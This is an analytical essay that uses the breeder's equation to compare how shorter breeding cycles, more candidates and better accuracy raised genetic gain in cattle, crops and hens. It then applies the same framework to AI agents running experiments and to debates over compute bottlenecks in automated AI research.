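In all three breeds, breeders apparently gained less per generation than before. In Holsteins, the gain per generation fell by a third, so a forecast that doubled the old rate of gain because the cycle had halved would have been 50% too high.

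This calculation is crude because the periods cover only six and four birth years, which makes the slopes uncertain. Allowing for the standard error of the change in slope, the last column could range from about 0.6 to 1.1 for Montbéliarde and Normande, and from about 0.61 to 0.72 for Holstein, so only the Holstein shortfall is clear.

France was also still in transition. The reduction in parents' age is for bulls born in 2015, but the gain is an average over 2012–2015, when parents were older, so the divisor is too large and the shortfall looks worse than it was. The intervals cover only the parents of bulls, and slower turnover among ordinary cows holds back the whole population. Also, the earlier bulls had entered progeny testing, while the later ones were bulls that companies had chosen to market. If companies became more selective between 2012 and 2015, that would show up as genetic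 gain.

In the US figures from Ruiz-López and colleagues, the combined age of the parents of bulls fell by a factor of 1.74 while gain rose by a factor of 2.15, so i × r × σ seems to have risen by a factor of 1.24, or about a quarter. In French Holsteins it seems to have fallen by a third, even though breeders in both countries used the same kind of test and the French relied heavily on American bulls as grandfathers of their own. The change in L was therefore a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Doublet and colleagues suggest that differences in merit indexes and breeding goals may explain why Holsteins did worse than the other French breeds, and such differences could also explain the gap between the two countries.

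Inbreeding also differed by breed. An animal is inbred to the extent that it inherited the same stretches of DNA from a common ancestor through both parents. These stretches appear as long runs where its two copies of the DNA match. By this measure, inbreeding in French Holsteins rose by 0.08 percentage points a year under progeny testing and by 0.55 under genomic selection. Montbéliarde and Normande showed no significant change. Pedigree records show a similar pattern for Holsteins and Montbéliardes, but in Normandes the yearly rate rose from 0.06 to 0.19.

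Faster turnover alone would raise inbreeding per year without changing it per generation. In Holsteins the rate per generation rose as well, from 0.39% to 1.36%, above the 1% that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization considers acceptable. Many breeders had expected the rate to fall, because DNA scores let them choose between brothers instead of taking the whole family. Doublet and colleagues suspect that Holstein breeders relied too heavily on a few elite bulls. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the average inbreeding coefficient also rose in North American Holsteins, from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. Inbreeding eventually reduces σ, but the French bulls were born too soon after the change for that to explain much of the Holstein shortfall.

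### Why fertility and health gained most

García-Ruiz and colleagues found that yearly gain rose three- to fourfold for fertility, lifespan and udder health, much more than for milk. These traits have low heritability. For daughter pregnancy rate, the usual measure of fertility, it is about 0.04, so a cow's own record has an accuracy of only 0.2. A progeny test with 100 daughters raises that to about 0.71, compared with 0.96 for a trait with a heritability of 0.4. Accuracy therefore had far more room to improve for fertility than for milk, and a DNA score improves it by pooling the records of thousands of other animals that carry the same markers.

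In Canada, the benefits were uneven across traits. Canadian Dairy Network's *Genetic Gain Before and After Genomics* (2017) compares total gain over the five years before genomic selection with the five years to 2016. The gain in milk rose from 355 kg to 603 kg, and the gain in protein from 11.8 kg to 24 kg. The gain in herd life, a score for how long cows last in the herd, tripled from 1.12 points to 3.36. Daughter fertility fell by 0.72 points in the first period and rose by 1.06 in the second.

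A shorter cycle can't reverse a trend by itself. It multiplies the gain in every trait by the same factor, so a trait that is getting worse would get worse faster. To reverse the decline in fertility, breeders had to select differently, either because they could now identify fertile animals or because they cared more about fertility. Canadian Dairy Network credits the better accuracy. Guinan's account of the US index suggests that priorities mattered as well. Fertility got more weight in net merit from 2006, and the long decline in Holstein bulls stopped around 2008, before the first official DNA scores. The ratios are also large partly because these traits had hardly been improving before, so a small absolute increase could triple the rate of gain.

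### The cycle can't halve again

Cole and Null's *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle* puts the US Holstein generation interval at 2.2 years. Wiggans and Carrillo describe the ages of bulls' parents as close to the biological minimum. Hoard's Dairyman's *Generation intervals in the age of genomics* reports that fathers are now commonly 1.5 years old when their calves are born, so they were about nine months old at conception. Most Holstein bulls now have mothers that had never calved before. Companies collect eggs from heifers aged 6 to 8 months, fertilise them in a laboratory and implant the embryos in other cows.

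According to eXtension, a young bull produces only 35–50% as much sperm as a mature one, so companies that use young bulls need to house nearly twice as many to sell the same amount of semen. Cole thinks generation intervals are unlikely to fall further without advanced laboratory methods, such as breeding from embryonic stem cells.

Reducing L raises the rate of improvement once. The new rate lasts as long as the other terms don't worsen, but it won't keep rising unless L keeps falling. US bulls fit this pattern so far, with a gain of $79 a year in 2016–2020 and an average of $85 since 2011. L could still fall for the parents of ordinary cows. On Guinan's figures, it averages 4 years for their fathers and 3.1 for their mothers, and bringing both down to 2 would cut the total from 11.4 years to 8.3. That would raise gain by 37% if the parents were still as good, but they probably would not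 be, because farmers need most of their heifers as replacements and can't be very choosy about mothers.

Any further large increase must come from selection intensity, accuracy or useful variation. Cole and Null find that substantial room for progress remains after about seven generations of genomic selection, so variation does not yet appear to be limiting progress.

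## Did shorter cycles pay off as well in crops and poultry?

Crop and poultry breeders can shorten their cycles far more than cattle breeders, because many crops grow several generations a year and a chicken can breed at 20 weeks. In simulations, the shortest cycles raise yearly gain more than sixfold. Breeders have measured much smaller gains in fields. Once they stop testing the parents and rely on DNA scores alone, each further round has typically added 2–3%, though in one experiment it added nothing.

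### Faster plants, same field trials

A breeder of wheat or lentils crosses two parents and then has to turn the mixed offspring into a variety that breeds true. Traditionally, breeders let the plants pollinate themselves for several generations. Where the parents had different versions of a gene, half of the second-generation plants carry both. Each round of self-pollination halves that share, to about 3% in the sixth generation. Cobb and colleagues estimate that most programmes, which grow two generations a year, need three years to produce a true-breeding line with enough seed for a yield trial.

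Speed breeding shortens each generation. Growers keep the plants in a chamber with extra light and a controlled temperature so that they flower early, and often harvest the seed before it ripens. Watson and colleagues reported in 2018 that this method could produce six generations of wheat or barley a year.

Doubled haploids replace the repeated self-pollination with a single step. Breeders produce a plant with one set of chromosomes instead of two, then double that set, so both copies of every gene are identical. The technique doesn't suit every crop population. It takes about ten times the resources in landraces (farmers' traditional varieties) as in modern breeding stock, according to *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces: a step toward closing the yield gap* (Rivera-Poulsen, Polzer and colleagues, 2025).

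Neither technique shortens a field trial. Li, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Strategies of preserving genetic diversity while maximizing genetic response*, simulated a lentil programme in which self-pollination in the field took 4 years. Moving it into a glasshouse cut that stage to 1.5 years (63%), but the whole cycle only fell from 8.5 years to 6 (29%), because the breeders still had to run the same trials before choosing parents. When they chose parents in the first or second generation after the cross, the glasshouse made no difference to gain, because self-pollination was no longer part of the cycle. By analogy, an AI agent that writes code faster does little to shorten a research cycle that consists mostly of long training runs.

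### The case for putting cycle time first

Cobb and colleagues think that most crop breeders have neglected L. These breeders wait for finished varieties before choosing parents, although a parent only needs a high true value. Cobb and colleagues would separate improving the population from producing varieties. Breeders would cross good plants as early as possible, and every so often take some plants out to turn into varieties.

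Cobb and colleagues point to a scheme that K. J. Frey and his students developed in the 1970s. In this scheme, breeders let each plant pollinate itself once, test its offspring in the field, and cross the best, all within a year. To estimate the possible gains in rice, Cobb and colleagues compared a four-year cycle that tests 1,000 lines, at a heritability of 0.3, with a one-year cycle that tests 100 lines, at a heritability of 0.2. The slow programme would gain 114 kg per hectare a year and the fast one 239 kg, even though the fast one would test only 400 lines in four years. With a heritability of 0.15, the fast programme would still gain 172 kg. Cutting the cycle to a quarter of its length therefore multiplied the yearly gain by 1.5 to 2.1. But they assumed these heritabilities, so the calculation can't show whether selection stays accurate after several quick rounds.

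Some field evidence also favours shorter cycles. Frey's group gained 5.4% a year in oats with the one-year cycle, while another oat programme with a three-year cycle gained 1.28% a year. A soybean programme with a two-year cycle gained 2.5% a year. These were different populations, and the fast oat programme also gained more per round than the slow one (5.4% against 3.8%), so cycle length can't explain the whole difference. Still, Frey's group achieved the best realised result for a short cycle in any of the crops here, and it kept a field test in every round.

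### Simulations of even shorter cycles

With genomic selection, breeders can skip the field test and choose parents using seedling DNA. Li and colleagues simulated this in lentils with cycles as short as half a year. The table gives the yearly gains relative to conventional selection. The last column is each gain multiplied by its cycle length.

| Source of the new parents | Cycle length | Gain per year | Gain per cycle |
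|---|---|---|---|
| Field-tested lines, conventional selection | 8 years | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Field-tested lines, genomic selection | 8.5 years | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| The same, with a glasshouse | 6 years | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Fixed lines before field trials | 5 years | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| The same, with a glasshouse | 2.5 years | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Second generation after the cross | 1 year | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| First generation after the cross | 0.5 years | 6.5 | 0.4 |

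The first genomic scheme gained 40% more than conventional selection despite a slightly longer cycle, mainly because the breeders used DNA to pick better crosses. Among the genomic schemes, shortening the cycle by a factor of 17 multiplied yearly gain by 4.6. The last reduction, from one year to half a year, added only 31%.

Declining accuracy caused part of the shortfall. In the two fastest schemes, all the field data dated from before the quick rounds began, and the DNA scores became less accurate with each round. Field-testing 50 second-generation families every cycle kept accuracy steady and raised yearly gain.

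Useful variation also shrank, nearly three times as fast with the half-year cycle as with the one-year cycle. Li and colleagues could slow this loss by choosing less closely related parents, but in the one-year scheme that reduced the gain from 0.35 to 0.15 standard deviations a year. Each scheme ran for only five cycles, or two and a half years for the fastest, so the sixfold gain covers only a short period. In a longer run with field-tested parents, genomic selection lost its lead over conventional selection after seven cycles.

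### What breeders measured in maize

Two German teams that shared members tried rapid cycling on the same maize landrace. They field-tested several hundred doubled-haploid lines, fitted a model to predict performance from DNA, and crossed the best lines. They then ran two more rounds of selection on DNA scores alone, without updating the model, and grew lines from every round in the same fields.

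Polzer, Auinger and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, selected for taller young plants and ran the experiment twice, with different founders. The first round of selection raised the height of young plants by 12–14%. The next two rounds added a little over 2% each in one run and nothing detectable in the other, although the DNA scores had predicted further gains in both.

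Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues selected for the total weight of the harvested plants. The first round of selection added 6% and the next two about 2% each, which narrowed the gap with seven commercial hybrids from 23% to 16%. They ran the experiment only once, so chance may account for some of the gains.

Both teams measured how well the original model predicted the lines from each round:

| Lines tested | Plant weight (Rivera-Poulsen) | Young height, replicate 1 (Polzer) | Young height, replicate 2 (Polzer) |
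|---|---|---|---|
| Starting population | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| After round 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| After round 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| After round 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

In all three columns, the model was much worse after the second round than at the start, and in replicate 2 it was useless by then. These estimates are noisy, and the recovery after the third round has no firm explanation. Polzer and colleagues also found that accuracy for flowering time, which they were not selecting for, barely changed. They suspect that strong selection creates combinations of markers and genes that were absent from the plants used to fit the model. If so, selecting plants by their DNA score is part of why the score becomes less accurate.

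Retraining the model on new field data can restore its accuracy. When Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues added lines from the first two rounds to the training data, accuracy for the third rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Polzer and colleagues got mixed results from retraining, and adding the second-round lines sometimes made predictions worse. Retraining also requires field trials, which the quick rounds were meant to avoid.

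Even 2% a round may be worthwhile if the rounds are cheap and quick. A round of conventional recurrent selection in maize takes two to three years and gains 2–4%. Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues think two extra DNA-based rounds would fit into the same time, raising the total to perhaps 6–8%. They did not run a conventional programme alongside to check.

The yearly advantage looks smaller in a larger trial in Mexico. In *Rapid Cycling Genomic Selection in a Multiparental Tropical Maize Population*, Zhang, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2017) completed each round in half a year, compared with 1.5 years for a conventional round. Grain yield rose from 8.40 to 9.05 tonnes per hectare over three rounds of genomic selection. They report a gain of 0.100 tonnes a year, which they calculate by doubling the gain per round and dividing by the 4.5 years of the programme. Dividing the whole rise by 4.5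 gives 0.14 instead. Conventional breeding of tropical hybrid maize in Africa has gained 0.109 tonnes a year, so with a cycle a third as long, the yearly gain was somewhere between slightly less than that and about a third more.

The quick rounds took only about a year and a half. The other three years went mostly to making the first crosses and to building and field-testing the population needed to fit the model. More rounds would spread that setup time over more gain, but only while the model remained accurate. An earlier programme that Zhang and colleagues describe did better, achieving about three times the yearly gain of conventional selection. It used simpler two-parent populations grown under drought and could fit in up to three rounds a year.

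### Wheat: 12% or 4%?

*Results from rapid-cycle recurrent genomic selection in spring bread wheat* (Dreisigacker, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that yield rose 12.3% over three rounds of selection, from 6.88 to 7.73 tonnes per hectare, averaged across two seasons. The gain differed greatly between seasons because the original parents yielded 6.11 tonnes in the first and 7.65 in the second. The third-round lines averaged 7.73 tonnes in both, so their advantage over the parents fell from 1.62 tonnes to 0.08.

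Another reason to doubt the first step is that the "original parents" in the trial had already been selected from among the ten best lines in each of their families. Offspring should on average be about as good as their parents, so selection can explain little of the 0.54-tonne jump from the parents to the first-round lines. The rise of 0.31 tonnes, or about 4%, from the first round to the third is a fairer measure of genomic selection.

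Dreisigacker and colleagues report a gain of 0.187 tonnes a year, but their formula gives 0.168. Dividing only the 0.31-tonne gain by the same five years gives 0.06. Earlier studies of the same institute's wheat found gains of 0.03 to 0.10 tonnes a year, depending on the growing conditions and the varieties used for comparison. Rapid cycling may therefore have raised yields faster than conventional breeding, but probably by less than the published comparison's factor of up to six.

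The programme also took 5 years instead of the planned 3.5, because the team had to repeat two rounds. In each round they had to sample seedlings, send DNA to a laboratory in Germany, and calculate scores before the plants flowered. They sowed possible parents on two or three dates so that the chosen ones would flower together, and small potted plants often produced too little seed. Speed breeding allows six generations of spring wheat a year, but the team managed three or four.

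### Chickens

Cocks lay no eggs, so poultry breeders traditionally judge them by the records of their female relatives. With DNA scores, breeders can breed from a cock as soon as he is mature, though they still wait for the hens' own laying records.

Büttgen, Simianer and Pook (2025), in *Analysis of different genotyping and selection strategies in laying hen breeding programs*, simulated a programme with a 63-week cycle and then halved the cycle for males only. They split the flock into two groups half a cycle apart and mated young cocks from one with older hens from the other. Genetic gain rose by 14–16%. The two-path formula predicts a 33% rise if the selected parents are as good as before, because their combined age falls by a quarter. The parents were worse, partly because accuracy for males fell from 0.72 to 0.63 in one version and from 0.83 to 0.79 in another. Inbreeding per year rose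 by 57–70%.

Halving the cycle for both sexes raised the gain by 34% over the original programme when each generation stayed the same size. That required keeping and testing twice as many females in the same period. When housing for hens was fixed, each generation had half as many female candidates, and the gain rose by 6%.

The breeder's equation roughly explains why the increase fell short of the expected doubling. Accuracy fell from about 0.83 to 0.66, and the breeders had to keep 22% of hens instead of 11%, which lowered selection intensity. With both changes, the equation still predicts a rise of about 40%. Loss of useful variation probably explains much of the remaining shortfall, since inbreeding per year about doubled.

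Wolc, Zhao and colleagues (2015) made a much more optimistic forecast. In *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens*, they calculated that halving the cycle could double yearly gain without faster inbreeding, even with 75% fewer birds. They used formulas, and Büttgen and colleagues warn that such forecasts depend heavily on the accuracy they assume. Büttgen and colleagues instead simulated individual birds and measured accuracy as it changed. The 2026 paper *Stochastic simulations to optimize genomic selection for laying hens* also found that the shortest cycle, 30 weeks, gave the largest gain, but with inbreeding above 1% a year.

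There is less evidence from real flocks. *Design of low density SNP chips for genotype imputation in layer chicken* describes a commercial line in which the company Novogen cut the age of sires from 90 weeks to 30. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* reports a side-by-side test by the company Hendrix Genetics, in which genomic selection gave 21–62% more response than the older method in three lines. The same paper puts the yearly improvement at 500–600% by assuming that each generation would gain as much as before with two generations a year instead of one every two years, which the simulations give good reason to doubt.

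### Is gain per year the right target?

Williamson and Leonelli (2022), in *Accelerating agriculture*, object to the growing use of yearly genetic gain as a measure of success in public crop breeding. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres that mainly serves poorer countries, wants its programmes to reach at least 1.5% a year. One programme could reach that figure by testing its plants in more of the environments where farmers will grow them, and another just by recycling parents faster. Since shortening L is usually the cheapest option, Williamson and Leonelli worry that the target will favour speed over adaptation to climate, crop diversity and the needs of small farmers.

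They base this on the research literature and their own work with breeders, and do not compare outcomes for farmers under fast and slow programmes. The maize trials show that other traits can change while yield improves. Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues selected against changes in height and flowering time, yet their plants grew 13 cm taller and flowered two days later. Cobb and colleagues would accept part of the criticism. They want each programme to start from a list of traits that farmers and buyers need, and to measure progress under farmers' own management.

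Yield gain is hard to measure. Breeders often estimate long-term progress by growing old and new varieties side by side, but diseases evolve, so a variety that resisted the local fungi in 1990 may be vulnerable today. Suppose it yielded 6 tonnes when new and yields 5.5 now, while a modern variety yields 7. The trial shows a gain of 1.5 tonnes, although yield potential has risen by only 1. *Study: Reported crop yield gains from breeding may be overstated* (Moser, 2026) describes an analysis of 849 wheat varieties at 17 locations in four countries. Yield rose by 73 kg per hectare a year, but only about half of that came from higher potential. The rest came from maintenance breeding, which keeps crops adapted to changing diseases and climate.

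Farmers need both kinds of progress, because yields would fall without the maintenance. The problem is less serious for the rapid-cycle trials, whose oldest and newest lines are only a few years apart, but it could inflate the conventional rates used for comparison. One of the wheat rates comes from growing varieties from a 50-year span in the same five seasons, so conventional breeding may have raised yield potential more slowly than that rate suggests.

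The table puts the cases together, with one row for dairy cattle. The last column is an inference from the results.

| Case | Type of evidence | Reduction in cycle | Change in gain | Term that held gain back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Holstein cattle | Predicted values of real animals | Parents' summed ages, 21.0 to 14.9 years | Yearly gain up 2.15 times | L, still long for mothers of cows |
| Oats | Realised, separate programmes | 3 years to 1 | 1.28% to 5.4% a year | None obvious |
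| Maize, Polzer and colleagues | Realised | Two extra rounds without field tests | About 2% per extra round in one replicate, none in the other | r |
| Maize, Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues | Realised | Two extra rounds without field tests | About 2% per extra round | r, and probably σ |
| Maize, Zhang and colleagues | Realised, compared with other programmes | 1.5 years to 0.5 | 0.10–0.14 tonnes a year, against 0.109 | L, because of the long set-up |
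| Spring wheat | Realised, compared with other programmes | Three quick rounds, in 5 years instead of the planned 3.5 | 0.06–0.17 tonnes a year, against 0.03–0.10 | L, because of logistics |
| Lentils | Simulated | 8.5 years to 0.5 | Yearly gain up 4.6 times | r and σ |
| Hens, males only | Simulated | 63 weeks to 31.5 | Up 14–16% | L of females, and r |
| Hens, both sexes, fixed housing | Simulated | 63 weeks to 31.5 | Up 6% | i, r and probably σ |

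## How much does testing more ideas add?

A breeder needs land, housing and feed for each extra candidate, so selection intensity (i) tends to rise slowly. AI agents could raise it abruptly, because they can propose and code thousands of experiments while a human team prepares a few. The gain depends on whether a few ideas are far better than the rest, and on whether the lab has enough chips to test all the ideas.

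### The best of N

Suppose a team tests N versions of one component, such as the optimiser, and can use only the best. Selection intensity is then how far the best score is expected to exceed the average, in standard deviations. The table shows how it grows with N if scores follow a bell curve. The last column shows the same for a much more uneven distribution, explained below.

| Candidates tested (N) | Expected best, bell curve | Compared with the best of 10 | The same comparison, heavy tail |
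|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.5 | 32 |

If accuracy (r) and useful variation (σ) stay the same, a thousand times as many tests yield only 2.5 times the gain per round.

The growth is slow because very good candidates are so rare under a bell curve. The chance that a candidate scores more than x standard deviations above the average falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of N usually lies near the level that one candidate in N exceeds, so we can set e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N and get

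x = √(2 ln N)

This estimate is somewhat too high (4.29 for 10,000 candidates, instead of 3.85), but its growth is about right. Doubling x requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 100 candidates to 100 million.

Some experiment loops can keep several changes instead of picking a single winner. When the kept changes add up, as they did in autoresearch, gain grows in proportion to the number of tests, but only if the extra ideas are as good as the first ones and don't overlap with them. Either assumption could be wrong. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) warns that average quality may fall when a company tests ten times as many ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap between well-known improvements to language models. Multiplying their separate effects predicts that training became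 21.7 times as efficient as with the LSTM, an older type of network, but together they made it only 7.9 times as efficient.

### When a few ideas are enormous

The last column of the table assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x, such as 1/x². If the power is k, setting 1/x^k equal to 1/N gives

x = N^(1/k)

With k = 2, a thousandfold increase in N multiplies the best result by √1000, or about 32. The factor is 10 with k = 3 and about 4 with k = 5. The distribution is less extreme if the logarithm of the effect follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 1, the same increase in N multiplies the typical best result by about 10.

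The breeder's equation fails for the heaviest of these tails, those with k of 2 or less, because true value then has no finite standard deviation. The σ a team measures in its first 100 candidates will be much lower than the σ it measures in its first 10,000, so a forecast based on the first 100 will be far too low.

Nobody appears to have fitted a tail to the distribution of effect sizes for machine-learning improvements, but in the available records the improvements vary greatly in size. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 40 seconds in August 2026. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) counted 91 steps. The median step improved on the previous record by 1.2%, and 32 steps improved on it by less than 1%, but six exceeded 20%. The average over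 the whole period was about 4.5% a step, nearly four times the median.

Five of the six largest steps were among the first twelve records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists these early records, including a new optimiser, Muon, that cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and a bundle of architecture changes that cut it from 22.3 to 15.2. Three AI systems that contributed much later improved the record by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%, according to *Aster* (2026), which describes one of them. Pooling large early steps with small late ones produces a heavy tail even if the steps at each stage follow a bell curve, so a team working on a mature recipe should base its forecasts on the distribution for mature recipes. The list of records also leaves out failed attempts, and many steps combine several ideas.

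Gains in the logs of AI agents are similarly lopsided. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent raised an image classifier's accuracy on a standard test from 69.67% to 96.59%. Its first idea, adding a common type of layer, supplied 79.5% of the gain. Measuring in percentage points exaggerates the first idea's share, since later ideas had fewer errors left to fix. If each halving of the error rate counts equally, the first idea supplied 56% of the gain. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a team of agents teaching a robot to insert pins. One idea raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points, and two later ideas raised it by 0.9 and 1.3.

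The most lopsided estimate covers the whole field, for which Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency up to 2023. Two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better rule for balancing model size against training data. Most of the other changes they tested gave less than a factor of two. They extrapolated the Transformer's contribution from small models, so the exact share is uncertain.

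The nearest actual estimate of the tail comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) studied 1,466 Bing experiments, each of which showed a change to some users and not to others. The largest measured improvement in Bing's main success measure was 24 standard deviations above the average, which would essentially never happen under a bell curve. They estimated k at 1.15 for that measure, which means that running a thousand times as many tests would multiply the best result by about 400. For two measures of long-run use, k was about 4, so the same increase would multiply it by only about 6. Changes to a website are a loose guide to AI research, but the difference suggests that the value of more tests can depend heavily on what a lab measures.

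### More tests of the same idea

These calculations assume that every candidate is an independent draw. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared independent draws with a search that builds on earlier results. LLMs proposed the ideas and wrote the code, and the experiments ran automatically. On a version of the speedrun task, the search clearly beat the best of 240 independent ideas with the same number of tests. Its best recipe, found after ten rounds with a stronger model, cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. By then, human contestants had reached 2.1 minutes by building on each other's records.

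Si and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas that score well. The average idea improved, but the best one did not, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to code. A lab that keeps only the best of N ideas gains little from a higher average score if the spread of scores shrinks.

Spending more effort on a run doesn't guarantee a better result either. In *Scientist World* (2026), the scores of AI research runs correlated weakly at best with GPU-hours (hours of chip time) and with the number of turns the agent took (rank correlation of at most 0.22). This is only weak evidence that extra effort is useless, because an agent may spend longest on the runs that are going badly.

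### The compute budget

Someone also has to run the tests, and this takes computing power, or compute:

number of runs = total compute / compute per run

A lab that wants a thousand times as many runs from the same chips has to make each run a thousand times smaller, which usually makes the results less accurate. The lab also can't gain much compute for experiments by cutting its final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments in 2024. Moving the other 10% to experiments would have added only 11% to the number of runs.

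Azevedo and colleagues show that the best way to divide a fixed budget among tests depends on k, the tail exponent of the distribution of effects. If k is above 3, a few large tests are best, because small ones are too noisy to change a decision. If k is below 3, many small tests are best, because most of the value comes from a few very large effects that even a small test can detect. They conclude that Bing's tests were larger than necessary. The result applies only partly to AI, because testing a change on a smaller model may alter the effect being measured, while running a smaller test at Bing only adds noise.

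A lab can partly avoid this trade-off by screening in two stages, testing many ideas in small runs and then repeating only the most promising ones at full size. In an example with invented numbers, a lab has enough compute for 100 full-size runs and wants to find the single best idea. A full-size run measures an idea's true value exactly. A small run uses a hundredth of the compute and has an accuracy of 0.5. True values and scores follow bell curves.

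| How the lab spends its budget | Expected gain, in units of σ |
|---|---|
| 10,000 small runs | 1.93 |
| 100 full-size runs | 2.51 |
| 5,000 small runs, then full-size runs of the best 50 | 3.31 |

In the last row, the lab uses small runs to select the top 1% of ideas, for which i is 2.67. Multiplying by the accuracy of 0.5 gives a gain of 1.33. The true values of the 50 selected ideas still vary, with a standard deviation of 0.88σ, and the best of the 50 is 2.25 standard deviations above their average, which adds another 1.98. The lab would need about 1,300 full-size runs, or 13 times the compute, to do as well with full-size runs alone. Even if small runs had an accuracy of only 0.2, the two-stage scheme would gain 2.74, which is still more than 100 full-size runs would gain.

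Cattle breeders had the same option, since they could use DNA scores to choose which young bulls to progeny-test.

The second stage can take more chip time than its likely benefit justifies, though. The agent that improved the image classifier later tried 18 ideas on a harder set of images, training each version for 100 passes through the data. The best raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The human team then skipped the planned 300-pass check because it didn't want to use another week of chip time to confirm a gain of 0.26 points. Full-size checks also come after the small runs, so they lengthen the cycle (L).

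### Does a lack of compute limit AI research?

Some forecasters expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without new chips. The main objection is that researchers need experiments, and experiments need compute. In terms of the breeder's equation, AI researchers could supply unlimited candidates, but a fixed stock of chips would limit how many the lab could test, which would limit the selection intensity, i.

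Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out an economist's version of this objection before replying to it. Let K be compute and L* be research labour, both equal to 1 today. The pace of progress is

pace = (½ K^ρ + ½ L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, unlimited labour makes the second term vanish, and the pace can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). Epoch AI, a research group, pointed to an estimate from US manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4, which would cap progress at about 6 times today's pace. With ρ = −0.2 the cap is 32, and with ρ = 0 there is none.

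Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The manufacturing studies cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many powers of ten. The studies also don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. He also thinks the scarce input is experiments rather than compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. This argument concerns i. He also expects better researchers to learn more from small runs, which concerns r, and to have better ideas, which concerns σ and the average candidate.

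Davidson points out that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models has fallen for a decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect are consistent with that fall, with total chip capacity growing about 3.3 times a year and training compute 4–5 times. This is some evidence against the sceptical argument that only experiments of that size count and that better algorithms don't make them more numerous. But labs also hired rapidly in those years, which would have hidden a mild bottleneck. Davidson thinks a cap below 10 is implausible, based largely on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

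Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the limit using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how much labs shifted from staff to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution measures the strength of that response. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a lack of compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually caps progress.

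The estimated elasticity depended on how experiments were counted. It was 2.58 when the input was raw compute, and −0.10 when the input was the number of runs of the largest current size that a lab could afford. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

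The two models make different assumptions about whether r, the accuracy of small runs as guides to the largest models, stays high as those models grow. If it does, a lab can keep its experiments small, and raw compute is the right measure. If r falls, the lab has to enlarge its experiments too and can run fewer of them on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a multiplier, so a lab that can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the largest size gets a thousand times as many useful experiments. They can't tell from their data whether that multiplier is changing.

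Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, so the number of large experiments each lab could run never changes in their data. One alternative way of calculating compute prices lowered their first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, though they describe their results as robust. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

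Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question through three imaginary companies with the same total compute:

| Company | Working time | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | As at a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class |

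AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of the time SlowCorp took. If making researchers slower, fewer and worse slows progress that much, he argues, making them faster, more numerous and better should speed it up by at least as much. His best guess is a speed-up of about 20 times.

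Since total compute is the same, the companies can do the same number of runs of any given size. The 20-fold gain therefore has to come mostly from better ideas (σ and the average candidate), better use of small runs (r) and quicker decisions between runs (L).

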